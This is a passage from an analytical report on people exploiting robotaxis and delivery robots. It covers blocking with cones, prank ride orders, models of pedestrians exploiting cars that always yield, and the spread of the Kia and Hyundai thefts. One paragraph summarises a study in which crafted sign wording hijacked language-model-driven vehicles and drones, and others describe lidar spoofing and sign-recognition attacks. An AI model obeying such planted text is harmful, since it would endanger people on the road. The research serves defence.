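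Hong presents the prank as a cybersecurity problem, although nobody broke into any system. Every participant used the app as any customer might, and each car correctly drove to the pickup point and waited. A security team looking for intruders would have found none. The exploit exists only at the level of the fleet, so a safety case that examines a single vehicle in its surroundings would miss it unless the maker has also asked what happens when many of its vehicles go to the same place.

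A dead-end street at dusk was a fairly harmless choice, and the participants seem to have meant it only as a joke. The same number of cars could do real harm on a road that fire engines use. The $5 charge is a sensible deterrent for one customer who changes his mind, but it is far too small to deter a group intent on disruption.

### Delivery and service robots

People interfered with robots long before driverless taxis were common. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, a 2015 paper by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, describes a robot they put to work in a Japanese shopping mall. Children persistently got in its way, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. The researchers combined a statistical model of when abuse was likely with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. This reduced the abuse in a real mall.

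The children had nothing to gain except amusement, so a lack of obvious motive is a poor reason for leaving interference out of a safety case. The study also estimated how likely people were to interfere in a given situation and changed the robot's behaviour to lower that probability, which makers of driverless cars rarely report doing. This approach may be harder to apply to a driverless taxi, because a mall is small and well observed, and the robot could move to a quieter corner, which a taxi in a traffic lane cannot do.

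Delivery robots on pavements carry goods instead of passengers, so blocking one doesn't endanger a passenger as blocking a driverless taxi can, but the goods give people a motive for theft. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that two people had tried to steal a food delivery robot in Los Angeles, and that its operator, Serve Robotics, had given the robot's video to the police. Obstructing a robot can also endanger other people, because a robot that freezes on a narrow pavement may force someone in a wheelchair into the road.

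### Deceiving sensors and software in the laboratory

Security researchers have shown that much more sophisticated attacks are possible, including some that aim to make a car's camera misread the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues took other academics' methods for hiding or faking traffic signs and tested them on recognition systems in commercially available cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the overall success rate across the systems was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

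The researchers think one important reason is that commercial systems commonly remember a sign once they have recognised it. A single clear view is enough for the system to register the sign, so an attack that hides it for only part of the approach achieves little. Earlier academic studies often measured success image by image, on software without this memory. A manufacturer that used those success rates in a safety case would overstate the danger. If it relied on the low average instead, it might overlook a function in its own car that fails every time.

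Other attacks target lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Takami Sato and colleagues built roadside equipment that tracks a moving car and interferes with this light. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), they report hiding an object from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h, with a success rate of at least 96 per cent. This answers an old objection that such attacks work only on stationary or slow vehicles. But the attack required custom-built equipment and knowledge of the sensor's timing, and many robotaxis also have cameras and radar that might still detect the object.

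Robots and vehicles that use language models to interpret what they see have a different weakness, because they can take written words as instructions. Luis Burbano and colleagues tested this in *CHAI: Command Hijacking against Embodied AI*, first released in 2025. They used software to search for sign wording and designs that would mislead the model. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8 per cent of cases against a driving model and 95.5 per cent against a system that tracks objects from a drone. It also worked most of the time on a small robotic car in the real world. The driving tests used a research model, so the 81.8 per cent figure is weak evidence about any taxi in service. A car that let such a model make its decisions might even react to the San Francisco resident's sign, which was meant for human drivers.

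The people in the incidents above blocked cars, covered sensors, ordered too many rides, climbed out of windows and bought plastic heads. None of them used a laser or a specially designed sign. The plastic heads come closest to the laboratory attacks because they deceive a camera, but that camera monitors the driver, not the road. People seem to have had little reason to try anything harder, since a cone costs almost nothing and works within seconds.

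The lack of recorded attacks on sensors such as lidar is only moderately reassuring. People easily notice and photograph a cone on a bonnet, but a successful attack on lidar could look like an ordinary perception failure, and the maker might record it as one. Laboratory success rates, like the simulated crashes discussed earlier, also do not show how often people will attempt such attacks. For now, a maker with limited time should probably spend more of it on people who put cones on bonnets or hold bumpers than on sensor attacks.

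### How large the problem is

By early December 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) without a driver, and were adding 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf. The known incidents are very few for that distance. Waymo called cases of people harassing riders "exceedingly rare" in 2024, when KQED reported that it was providing about 100,000 rides a week. It called the January 2026 attack a "rare occurrence", and told CNN that the problems CNN had found affected a tiny fraction of its rides. These statements are probably true, but none included a count of incidents.

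Publicly known cases of attacks and harassment involving occupied cars amount to about one per 3 million Waymo trips, which is a rough minimum for the true rate. The Star, Hoodline and Gazetteer SF describe six or seven cases from 2024 and 2025, depending on whether two of them are the same incident. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, about three times as many as in 2024, for a total of roughly 20 million over the two years.

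The true rate must be higher, because many incidents never become public. In Denver, Waymo counted at least 30 incidents but its investigator reported only seven to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Watson's story reached the press two months after the attack, and the prank with 50 orders became news only when its organiser publicised it three months later. If only one case in ten became public, the rate would be one per 300,000 trips, or about 50 a year at the 2025 volume. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but it illustrates how an event can be rare for any one rider and still happen about once a week.

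No complete count of these incidents exists. The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting reports, and its entry on the May attack is based on a single newspaper article. Police forces file similar events under different headings, and prosecutors may not treat them as crimes. CNN had to combine government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and social media videos to document hundreds of incidents of various kinds, most of which involved no adversary. Waymo has cameras on every car and could presumably produce a far better count than anyone outside the company.

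Averages over the whole fleet can also hide how concentrated the problem is. Waymo's cars drove about 48 million miles across all its cities from September to late November 2026, so 30 eggings average one per 1.6 million miles. But all 30 happened within the 60 square miles that Waymo serves in Denver, and the police attribute them to one man. The national rate would fall sharply if he stopped and could double if one equally determined person joined in. Random hardware failure rates do not depend on a single source in this way, because one faulty part does not cause separate failures in thirty cars.

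Most of the harm so far has been a nuisance. Protesters, pranksters and the man in Denver have wasted companies' time, left them with cleaning bills and delayed some other road users. Waymo's own data show 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than average human drivers would have over the same distance, and the recorded harm from interference is far too small to cancel that benefit. But crash statistics leave out harm that occurs without a collision, such as a passenger spending ten minutes thinking he is about to die.

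Incidents involving occupied cars therefore deserve more weight than their share of the total suggests. Koopman calls rider safety a scaling problem that appears as companies go from 100 robotaxis to 1,000 and then 10,000. If trips tripled again, as they did in 2025, and the rate of these incidents per trip stayed the same, three times as many people would be trapped, even if nobody learned anything new about the cars.

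## Why predictable machines invite exploitation, and how far robots resemble cameras

A driverless car that almost always stops for pedestrians is safer for someone who steps out by accident, but it also gives other people a reason to step out on purpose.

### The crossing game

A pedestrian stands at the kerb as a car approaches. Crossing now saves him a wait worth *b*, a collision would cost him *L*, and *p* is the probability that the car does not yield. If every failure to yield ends in a collision, crossing is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* on average, and waiting is worth nothing. Crossing therefore pays when

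*p* < *b* / (*b* + *L*)

Suppose *b* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, so the threshold is about 0.001. If human drivers fail to yield 1 per cent of the time, crossing in front of one is worth about −9, and the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car fails to yield 0.01 per cent of the time, crossing is worth about 0.9, and he goes, even though his tastes and manners are the same.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on *L*. Someone who considers a collision as bad as a million such waits has a threshold of one in a million, and would wait for both cars.

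The pedestrian in the example never gets hit by a human driver, because he never steps out in front of one. A driverless car hits him once in 10,000 crossings. The most dangerous car for him is one just reliable enough that he will step out in front of it, since it would hit him almost once in 1,000 crossings. Better brakes still help, because a worse car would hit far more of the people who step out without looking. But if enough people respond as he does, improving a mediocre car could raise injuries before it lowers them.

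The pedestrian also has to know whether the car coming is driverless. If he can't tell, his risk depends on the average of the two failure rates, and crossing is worthwhile only once about 91 per cent of the cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that this uncertainty may make people wait while driverless cars are a minority. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, and the lamp Japan has proposed would make other driverless cars recognisable too.

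### What the models predict

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball's 2016 summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because they have more to lose than the driver, who might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car removes that doubt, so pedestrians can cross when they like as long as the car has room to see them and brake. Cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason.

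Millard-Ball expects driverless cars to be slow in dense city centres, and people to walk or cycle for some trips instead. He sees this partly as an opportunity, and suggests that planners could create streets designed for people on foot. Pedestrians who use a crossing where the law gives them priority have done nothing wrong, even if the operator would rather they waited. He also expects driverless cars to exploit one another by cutting in front of a car that is sure to brake. His argument is a thought experiment set in 2050, when nearly every car is driverless, so it is weak evidence of how people behave while most cars still have drivers.

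Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, modelled how such behaviour develops over many encounters. In each encounter, the person and the machine either give way or push on. Write *R*<sub>CC</sub> for what the person gains when both give way, and *R*<sub>DC</sub> for what he gains by pushing on while the machine gives way. People drift towards whatever has paid them better. In one version of the model, if the machine always gives way, the share *x* of people who also give way changes at the rate

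*x*(1 − *x*)(*R*<sub>CC</sub> − *R*<sub>DC</sub>)

People save time by pushing on against a machine that yields, so *R*<sub>DC</sub> is the larger of the two and the rate is negative. The share of people who give way therefore falls towards zero, whatever it was at the start.

Always yielding is not necessarily dangerous. That depends on whether it is riskier for one side to push on than for both to give way. Zhang and colleagues simulated two vehicles meeting on a narrow road with gravel on either side, and chose settings to represent four kinds of encounter.

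| Encounter the settings represent | Crash risk when both give way | Crash risk once people always push on |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with stop signs | 0.078% | 0.109% |
| Ordinary lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% |
| Narrow road with a constant hazard, such as falling rocks | 0.147% | 0.134% |
| High-speed lane change | 0.057% | 0.044% |

Exploitation raises the risk by 40 per cent in the first row and 26 per cent in the second, and lowers it in the other two. On a hazardous road, two polite drivers spend longer in danger while they decide who goes first. On a fast road, slowing down to be polite can cause a crash.

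The model assumes that people respond to the time they gain and ignore the risk of a crash because they are too inexperienced to estimate it. In the crossing game, by contrast, only fear of a collision holds the pedestrian back. It is reasonable to assume that drivers jostling at low speed ignore the risk, but doubtful that a pedestrian in front of a moving car does. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody changes their mind during an encounter, which they list among the model's main limitations.

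### Whether people exploit machines that yield

In money games, where nobody can get hurt, many people exploit a cooperative machine. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used a game in which the first player can trust the second to divide the winnings. The second player chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 points while the partner gets nothing. In the United States, 75 per cent chose the equal split when their partner was human, but only 34 per cent when it was an AI program. The second players already knew that their partner had trusted them, so they weren't protecting themselves against a machine they expected to cheat.

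In Japan the shares were 66 and 56 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese players who exploited the program also reported more guilt than Americans who did, at 2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Makers should therefore be careful about applying one country's exploitation rate to another. Culture does not guarantee good treatment, though, since the children who kicked a robot in a shopping mall were in Japan.

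People seem to respond to a machine's policy as well as to the fact that it is a machine. In the experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated less with programs that always cooperated than they did with other people, but they cooperated with programs designed to act fairly about as much as with humans. However, players and programs exchanged messages before each round, which a pedestrian and an approaching car can hardly do.

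The results are more mixed when people imagine risking injury themselves. *Wait or cross?* (2026) surveyed 493 people in Australia, who said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. Another survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, found the opposite in all but one of its pedestrian scenarios. The researchers suggest the exception arose because people expected automated cars to obey traffic rules more strictly.

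People are also cautious in experiments where they choose when to cross. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants pressed a button when they would start crossing in front of an approaching automated vehicle. When the vehicle yielded, over 90 per cent waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. In 118 of 3,000 trials, participants pressed before the vehicle had shown what it would do, but it was still far away, so this looks more like ordinary judgement of a gap than exploitation.

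Participants in experiments like this have good reason to wait, because the car may not stop. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that in 22 of the studies it covered (71 per cent), the car could either yield or drive on. In two more it never yielded. The review notes that people who expect the car to stop every time might step straight into the road. Most of this research therefore cannot show how people treat a car that always stops.

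Soni and Fox used a real vehicle, which also sometimes did not slow down. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts with it. Their choices fitted a model in which getting in each other's way was only as bad for them as a three-second delay. If *b* is one second and *L* is three, crossing is worthwhile even when the car fails to yield almost a quarter of the time. Taking that chance was not reckless, because the car moved at 0.2 metres per second and a person on board was ready to cut the power, but it tells us very little about a taxi at 40 km/h. Even in this experiment, almost everyone who came within the last half-metre or so of a collision gave way.

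On a real street, most pedestrians crossed in front of a seemingly driverless car even after it had moved towards them, according to earlier observations cited in *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019). This is consistent with exploitation, but people also cross in front of human drivers who creep forward.

Exploitation may be confined to a minority of drivers. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) showed 36 drivers videos of traffic situations, pausing each just before it became clear what the other vehicle would do. The 12 drivers with an aggressive style were more likely to take advantage of an automated vehicle than of a human driver, but the 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers were not. The groups are small and the drivers' answers had no consequences, but the pattern resembles that at speed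 cameras, where only some drivers were manipulators.

Reports of drivers exploiting robotaxis are easier to find than to interpret. An Austin woman told InsideEVs that she regularly cuts off Waymos (*Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*). A passenger quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that other vehicles cut in when the robotaxi hesitates, leaving it unable to move. But many bystanders help robots in public places, and *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes people clearing a path for them and adjusting their own movements to help.

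These studies show that some people will exploit a machine when they are confident it will yield, and that most hold back when they aren't confident. None of the studies tracked the same people for months as they got used to a car that always stops.

### Commitment

A human driver decides at the crossing whether to give way, and can bluff. The maker of a driverless car makes that decision months earlier, in software, and every car in the fleet follows it. In effect, the maker announces its policy first and the public responds to it.

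Game theorists call the side that commits first a Stackelberg leader, and committing first is often an advantage. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an earlier model of Norwegian zebra crossings in which the cyclist moves first by riding out, and the driver's best response is to yield. The maker of a driverless car also moves first, but it has committed the car to yielding, which is the losing move in Chicken.

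In theory the maker could commit to having the car yield less often. If the car failed to yield 0.11 per cent of the time, just above the threshold in the example, a well-informed and calculating pedestrian would never step out, and the car would never hit him. But children, drunk people and people looking at their phones step out without calculating. For every 10,000 who did so, the car would hit 11 instead of one. No regulator should accept a threat that protects people who understand it at the expense of those who don't.

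Computer scientists study this order of moves under two names. In strategic classification, someone publishes a rule that sorts people by their observable features, and people then change their features to get a better result. A person with features *x* presents himself as

*x*\* = argmax<sub>*x*′</sub> [*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)]

where *f*(*x*′) is what the rule gives someone who looks like *x*′, *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of looking that way, and argmax picks the *x*′ that leaves him best off. A driver who brakes for a speed camera is paying a small cost to look like someone who keeps to the limit.

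Waymo's behaviour at crossings is another example. When the newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler took one step into a San Francisco crosswalk and stopped, the cars often drove past him. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen such cases. Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* This is a reasonable way to tell people who are crossing from people who are waiting, but anyone who knows about it can easily make a car stop by walking forward as if to cross.

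Performative prediction covers the more general case, in which using a model changes the data that the model is supposed to describe. The expected loss from a model with settings *θ* is

PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*z* ~ D(*θ*)</sub> [ℓ(*z*; *θ*)]

where ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the loss in a situation *z*, E is the average, and D(*θ*) is the mix of situations that arises once the model is in use. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. This is the same correction as replacing P(*a*) with P(*a* | *d*) in the formula for expected harm.

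The obvious remedy is to retrain on new data. If people respond mildly to each change, repeated retraining converges on a policy that suits the behaviour it produces. If they respond strongly, each version can end up adjusting to behaviour that the last one caused. Even a stable policy may be a poor one. Suppose a maker slows its cars a little every time the data show people stepping out closer to them. The cars could end up at a crawl, and the data would seem to justify it, even though a different policy would have kept most people on the kerb.

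### Possible replies and their costs

One response is to make the car less predictable. Soni and Fox tested a method in which the car becomes more likely to yield as it gets closer to the pedestrian, but always has a small chance of not slowing down. Zhang and colleagues examined a similar strategy, in which both sides randomise their choices so that neither can do better by changing strategy. At the simulated stop-sign junction, their figures imply a crash risk of about 0.095 per cent, slightly lower than the risk of always yielding. In the ordinary lane change, the implied risk is about 0.148 per cent, roughly twice that of always yielding.

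Zhang and colleagues prefer a policy in which the car pushes on just often enough that people do better by giving way. At the stop-sign junction, it would have to push on in slightly more than 26 per cent of encounters. People would then learn to give way, and the crash risk would be about a fifth lower than with a car that always yields. That gain is worthwhile, but it comes from a simulation and appears only after people have learned. Until then, many of the people the car meets will expect it to stop, even though it pushes on in about one encounter in four.

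A milder option is to drive assertively without accepting more collisions. Soni and Fox point out that people dislike vehicles coming close to them, so a small invasion of personal space might replace the threat of a crash. The pedestrian in the crossing game gains about 0.9 by stepping in front of the driverless car. If the car creeps forward and alarms him half the time, and each alarm bothers him as much as two waits, his expected loss is 1, which exceeds the gain, so he stays on the kerb. The probability of a collision has not changed. This would not deter someone who wants to trap the car, like the man in Denver, and it is unpleasant for an elderly person who crosses slowly.

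Waymo has taken roughly this course. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a Waymo manager who said the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic. Passengers found the cars more useful downtown. Residents also noticed cars accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had passed the bonnet. Police stopped one car for an illegal U-turn, though Bindley does not establish that the new settings caused the turn.

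The overall safety record remains good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That comparison cannot show whether the cars would have crashed even less often with gentler settings.

Legal penalties change what the pedestrian can expect to gain without changing the car's behaviour. Michieli and Badia modelled a cyclist who meets a driverless car at a zebra crossing. Without a fine, he rides out and the car stops. When they added a fine for crossing without priority, the only stable outcome was that he waits and the car drives on. But they also raised the value of waiting from 3 to 15 when the car stops. The fine alone would not have been enough, because at the old value a fined cyclist would still get 5 by riding out in front of a stopping car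 and only 3 by waiting. They also assume that every offender pays the fine.

In practice the chance of a fine matters more than its size. Suppose crossing early saves ten seconds, worth 5 cents to someone who values his time at $18 an hour, and the small risk of a collision reduces his gain to 4.5 cents. A fine of $4.50 is enough to deter him if one crossing in 100 leads to a fine, but it has to be $4,500 if only one in 100,000 does. Stricter enforcement would also affect people who were not exploiting anything, as would fences along pavements, another option Millard-Ball mentions.

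The last reply is to plan for the worst case. The taxi in the first section takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To be sure of stopping for someone who might step out 2 metres ahead, it can travel at no more than about 10 km/h. At half a metre, the limit is about 3 km/h. A busy pavement always has somebody that close to the road, so a taxi that guarded against every possible step would have to travel slower than walking pace.

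Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, measured a less extreme version of this problem in simulation. Their car could not tell at first whether the person crossing ahead was walking or riding a Segway. A planner that guarded against both possibilities throughout never failed in 1,000 trials and took 6.27 seconds on average. An optimistic planner that acted on its best guess took 4.49 seconds, but hit the person or left the road in 11 per cent of trials. A third planner, which took into account that it would learn more as the person moved, also had no failures and took 4.73 seconds.

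This result suggests that much of the delay caused by caution is avoidable, at least with people who behave roughly as the planner predicts. The third planner can ignore a type of person while it assigns that type a probability below 20 per cent. When the simulated person behaved like a type to which the planner had assigned a probability as low as 5 per cent, the planner failed in 3.3 per cent of trials. The most cautious planner still had no failures. A strategic person has a reason to act out of character, so learning may save time but also introduce a new weakness.

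Excessive caution can also cause crashes, because the driver behind may react too late to an unnecessary stop. Ma and Zhang cite an analysis in which rear-end collisions made up 64.2 per cent of crashes between automated and human-driven vehicles, compared with 28.3 per cent of those between human drivers. These are shares of crashes, so the difference could arise simply because automated cars have fewer crashes of other kinds.

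Rules that define a safe distance at each moment do not solve the problem of exploitation. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, argue that such frameworks, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, deal with short-term reactions but leave a gap on strategic behaviour. Even if a car always keeps the required distance, people in a neighbourhood can learn from its behaviour to walk out in front of it.

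### Comparing robots with cameras

A speed camera applies a fixed rule, and a driverless car mostly does too. Several factors affect what a Waymo car does at a crosswalk, but most incidents so far stem from a rule as simple as the camera's: the car does not drive into a person or a cone directly in front of it.

Trying to exploit a slow-moving car carries little risk, because the person can step back and lose only a few seconds. They also find out immediately whether it worked, whereas a driver caught by a camera may not find out until a fine arrives. In these respects, people should learn about cars faster than about cameras. But a failed attempt against a fast car can be fatal, rather than just leading to a fine.

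That difference limits what anyone can safely learn by trial. A pedestrian who wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would need about 3,000 crossings without a failure, which at ten a day would take most of a year. Most people who step out confidently have not done this and rely instead on what they have seen, heard or read. If they are wrong, they could end up in hospital, whereas a driver who is wrong about a camera would be fined.

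Punishment is weaker for people who exploit self-driving cars, because the company must persuade the police or prosecutors to act. The car films the offender, often from several angles, but a pedestrian has no number plate, and even a clear picture of his face is of little use if nobody is looking for him.

People also have less reason to exploit driverless cars than speed cameras. Drivers pass the same camera every day and want to go faster each time, so they keep benefiting from a way to evade it. Most pedestrians only want a driverless taxi to let them cross, and they rarely meet one outside certain cities. This may be the main reason interference has been rare, but it will become weaker as fleets grow.

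The operator of a driverless fleet can change the rule far more quickly than a road authority can. France took over three years to introduce cameras that photographed motorcycle plates. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that when Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, it updated their software and kept the cars in service. But no update can remove the rule that people exploit most, which is that the car must stop for a person in its path. The maker can still change the car's speed, its route, where it waits and how it behaves once it has stopped.

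An update also changes the rule without notice to the people who learned the old one. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo took him "off guard" when it accelerated just after he had cleared it. In the crossing game, if the failure rate rises from 0.01 to 0.11 per cent and nobody notices, people keep crossing as before and the car hits 11 times as many of them.

### Which camera findings carry over

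| Finding from speed cameras | Does it apply to driverless vehicles? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People respond to what they believe about the machine, even if it is false | Yes | Nobody has enough crossings of his own to know the true failure rate |
| A minority does most of the deliberate exploiting | Probably | Ma and Zhang found an effect only among aggressive drivers, and one man caused all the known eggings in Denver |
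| The machine does more good than harm in spite of adaptation | So far | Waymo's crash rate is much lower than that of human drivers |
| Keeping people uncertain about enforcement improves safety | Not for braking | A hidden camera injures nobody, but a car that stops unpredictably can |
| Evasion roughly doubled in a year and fell more slowly | No | Those rates reflect New York's plates, tag sellers and camera contracts |
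| Removing the gain works better than catching offenders, as with average-speed cameras | Untested | A car could perhaps pull away sooner or take another route, but trials would have to show that this reduces interference |
| Behaviour changes for months or years after the machine arrives | Untested | The experiments are too short to show it |

The last row matters most for a safety case. Longer experience with cameras sometimes weakened the effect and sometimes strengthened it, so a maker cannot use the camera record to predict how pedestrians' behavior will change as they get used to its cars. A company with cars in several cities could find out by comparing how closely people step out in front of its cars in districts where they have run for years and in similar districts where they have just arrived.

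## How an exploit spreads

Most people who use an exploit saw somebody else do it, watched a video, or bought a product that carries it out for them. One pedestrian or prankster barely changes how often the events in a safety case occur, but thousands of imitators can make its estimated frequencies badly wrong.

### From discovery to common use

An exploit takes less skill to discover when people can see the weakness from outside the machine. Researchers needed custom equipment and knowledge of the sensor's timing to hide objects from a moving car's lidar. But anyone who has watched a driverless car wait behind an obstacle could think of stopping one with a traffic cone, and several people may have the idea independently. Each additional car on the street gives more people the chance to notice this kind of weakness.

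Someone who discovers an exploit may have good reason to keep it secret. A driver who has found a way to read email at the wheel could lose that ability if the carmaker hears about it. But a protester or a teenager who wants an audience gains by showing the trick to as many people as possible. People can also learn of some exploits just by seeing them, since passers-by notice a cone on a bonnet but not a plastic head in front of a cabin camera.

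Whether others copy it depends on what it costs to try, what they gain, and what happens if someone catches them.

| Exploit | Skill | Cost | Visible to bystanders | Reward | Risk of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone on a driverless taxi | None | Almost nothing | Yes | Publicity, or a quieter street | Low |
| Plastic head that fools a driver monitor | None, once bought | $20–50 | Hardly | Freedom to stop watching the road | Low, unless the car crashes |
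| Theft of a car with weak security | Little, once shown | Almost nothing | Yes, in videos | A joyride and attention | Low, since police solve few car thefts |
| Laser that hides an object from lidar | High | Custom equipment | No | None for most people | Unclear |

Sellers can spread an exploit to people who would never have worked it out, because a buyer needs money instead of skill. Sellers also have a reason to advertise, and to design a replacement when the system's maker blocks the old product. But authorities can act against a trade, as several American states did when they tightened the rules on temporary tags. They can't use the same approach against exploits that need only a traffic cone or a person willing to stand in front of a car.

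### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a model of how sales of a new product grow. It also gives a simple account of how an exploit spreads. The number of people who start using it each week is

(*p* + *qF*)(*M* − *A*)

where *A* is the number of adopters so far, *M* is the eventual total, and *F* = *A*/*M* is the share who have already adopted. The last bracket is the number of people still to come. Each of them has a weekly chance *p* of starting without copying another user, and a further chance *qF* of copying one, which grows as the exploit becomes more common.

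Suppose 1,000 people will eventually use some trick, with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4 a week. About 10 people start in the first week, nearly all of them independently. Once 100 people use it, newcomers arrive at a rate of (0.01 + 0.04) × 900 = 45 a week. Adoption peaks after

ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*) = ln 40 / 0.41 ≈ 9 weeks,

when about 490 people use the trick and 105 more start each week. It then slows because few people are left to recruit. Only 9 per cent of the eventual users have started by week 4, but 83 per cent have by week 13.

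Cutting *p* to a tenth of its value, perhaps by keeping the weakness secret, delays the peak to week 15 but hardly lowers it. Halving *q*, perhaps by removing videos, delays the peak to week 14 and cuts it to about 55 newcomers a week. The eventual total stays at 1,000 in both cases because the model holds *M* fixed. Making the trick less rewarding, or removing the weakness, would lower *M*.

These values are illustrative. To estimate them for a real exploit, a maker would need the date each person first used it, with records starting before it became popular. The maker would also need the dates of any countermeasures and a rough idea of how many people had the opportunity to use the exploit. It would have to count people rather than incidents. For example, the police attribute the 30 or so incidents in Denver to one man, so they add only one adopter.

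Even with perfect counts, a maker could not work out the eventual total, *M*, early on. While *A* is small, the number of newcomers is roughly *pM* + *qA*, so early counts can be used to estimate the product *pM* but not *p* or *M* separately. With 50 users so far, the example gives 28.5 newcomers a week. If *M* were 10,000 and *p* were 0.001, there would be 29.9. A maker could hardly tell these two cases apart, although the second ends with ten times as many users.

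The model also leaves out people who lose interest, people who use the exploit repeatedly, and any response by the maker. All three mattered in a wave of car thefts in the United States, the best-measured case of an exploit spreading among drivers and vehicles.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

For years Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the right key is present. Immobilisers were standard on only 26 per cent of their 2015 models, compared with 96 per cent for all other makers combined, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims. Thieves found a quick way to start the cars without a key or special tools.

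At first the method seems to have spread locally. *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) examined police figures from 63 cities and found that thefts of these cars rose disproportionately early in just three: Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee. In Milwaukee they rose by more than 2,500 per cent, and teenagers there filmed themselves stealing the cars. A clear warning came in December 2021, six months before the method became famous, when the Highway Loss Data Institute (2021) reported that theft claims for the two makes were over 30 times their 2019 level in Wisconsin, Milwaukee's state, and over 10 times in Colorado.

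The videos went viral in June 2022. Rollins compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other cars in 60 cities, leaving out the three where the method was already known. Over the next 15 months, thefts of the vulnerable makes rose from about 10 to 75 a month in the average city, a total of about 64,000 extra thefts. Between December 2021 and December 2022, total car thefts doubled in Chicago and tripled in Dayton, but rose by only 50 per cent in Atlanta, according to USAFacts (2023).

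Social ties explain some of the difference. Using data on Facebook friendships, Rollins found about 55 per cent more thefts of these makes in cities with closer ties to Milwaukee. The influence of these ties was nearly three times as strong in the first six months as over the whole period. This is consistent with people copying a method they learned from friends, since the well-connected cities would hear of it first and the others would catch up.

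The rise in thefts levelled off after about eight months. In the worked example, almost everybody who will adopt the trick has done so after 18 weeks, so the thefts spread roughly half as fast as the trick in the example. This comparison is crude because it assumes that the number of thefts follows the number of thieves.

For most of the new thieves, attention seems to have been a bigger reward than money. Relative to other cities, arrests for car theft in the well-connected cities rose by 33 per cent among people aged 18 to 25 but did not rise among those aged 31 to 35. This age pattern does not prove that attention was the motive, since young people also see more of these videos and take more risks. If people had been stealing cars to commit other crimes, those crimes might have increased too, but most kinds did not. Rollins describes a feedback loop in which platforms promote a popular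 video, which teaches more people the method and makes it more rewarding to film another theft. The risk of punishment was small, because police cleared only about 9 per cent of car thefts with an arrest in 2022.

Hyundai tried to get the videos taken down, but Fortune (2023) reported that new ones kept appearing and led to more waves of thefts. Deleting the original video does little to stop an exploit once thousands of people know the method.

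*Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*, a February 2023 announcement by the American regulator NHTSA, linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised* calls that an undercount and says the press had described 42 crashes by then. Nobody appears to have kept an official total. A safety analysis of a car's brakes and steering would not have revealed that a weakness in its locks could endanger people on the road.

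### What the software fix achieved

The same announcement introduced a free software upgrade for about 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias. The upgrade lets the car start only if the key is in the ignition. It arrived eight months after the videos went viral, about when the rise in thefts was levelling off.

Owners had to take their cars to a dealer, and many did not. The table gives the Highway Loss Data Institute's estimates from two dates, the earlier from IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024).

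| | To December 2023 | To December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
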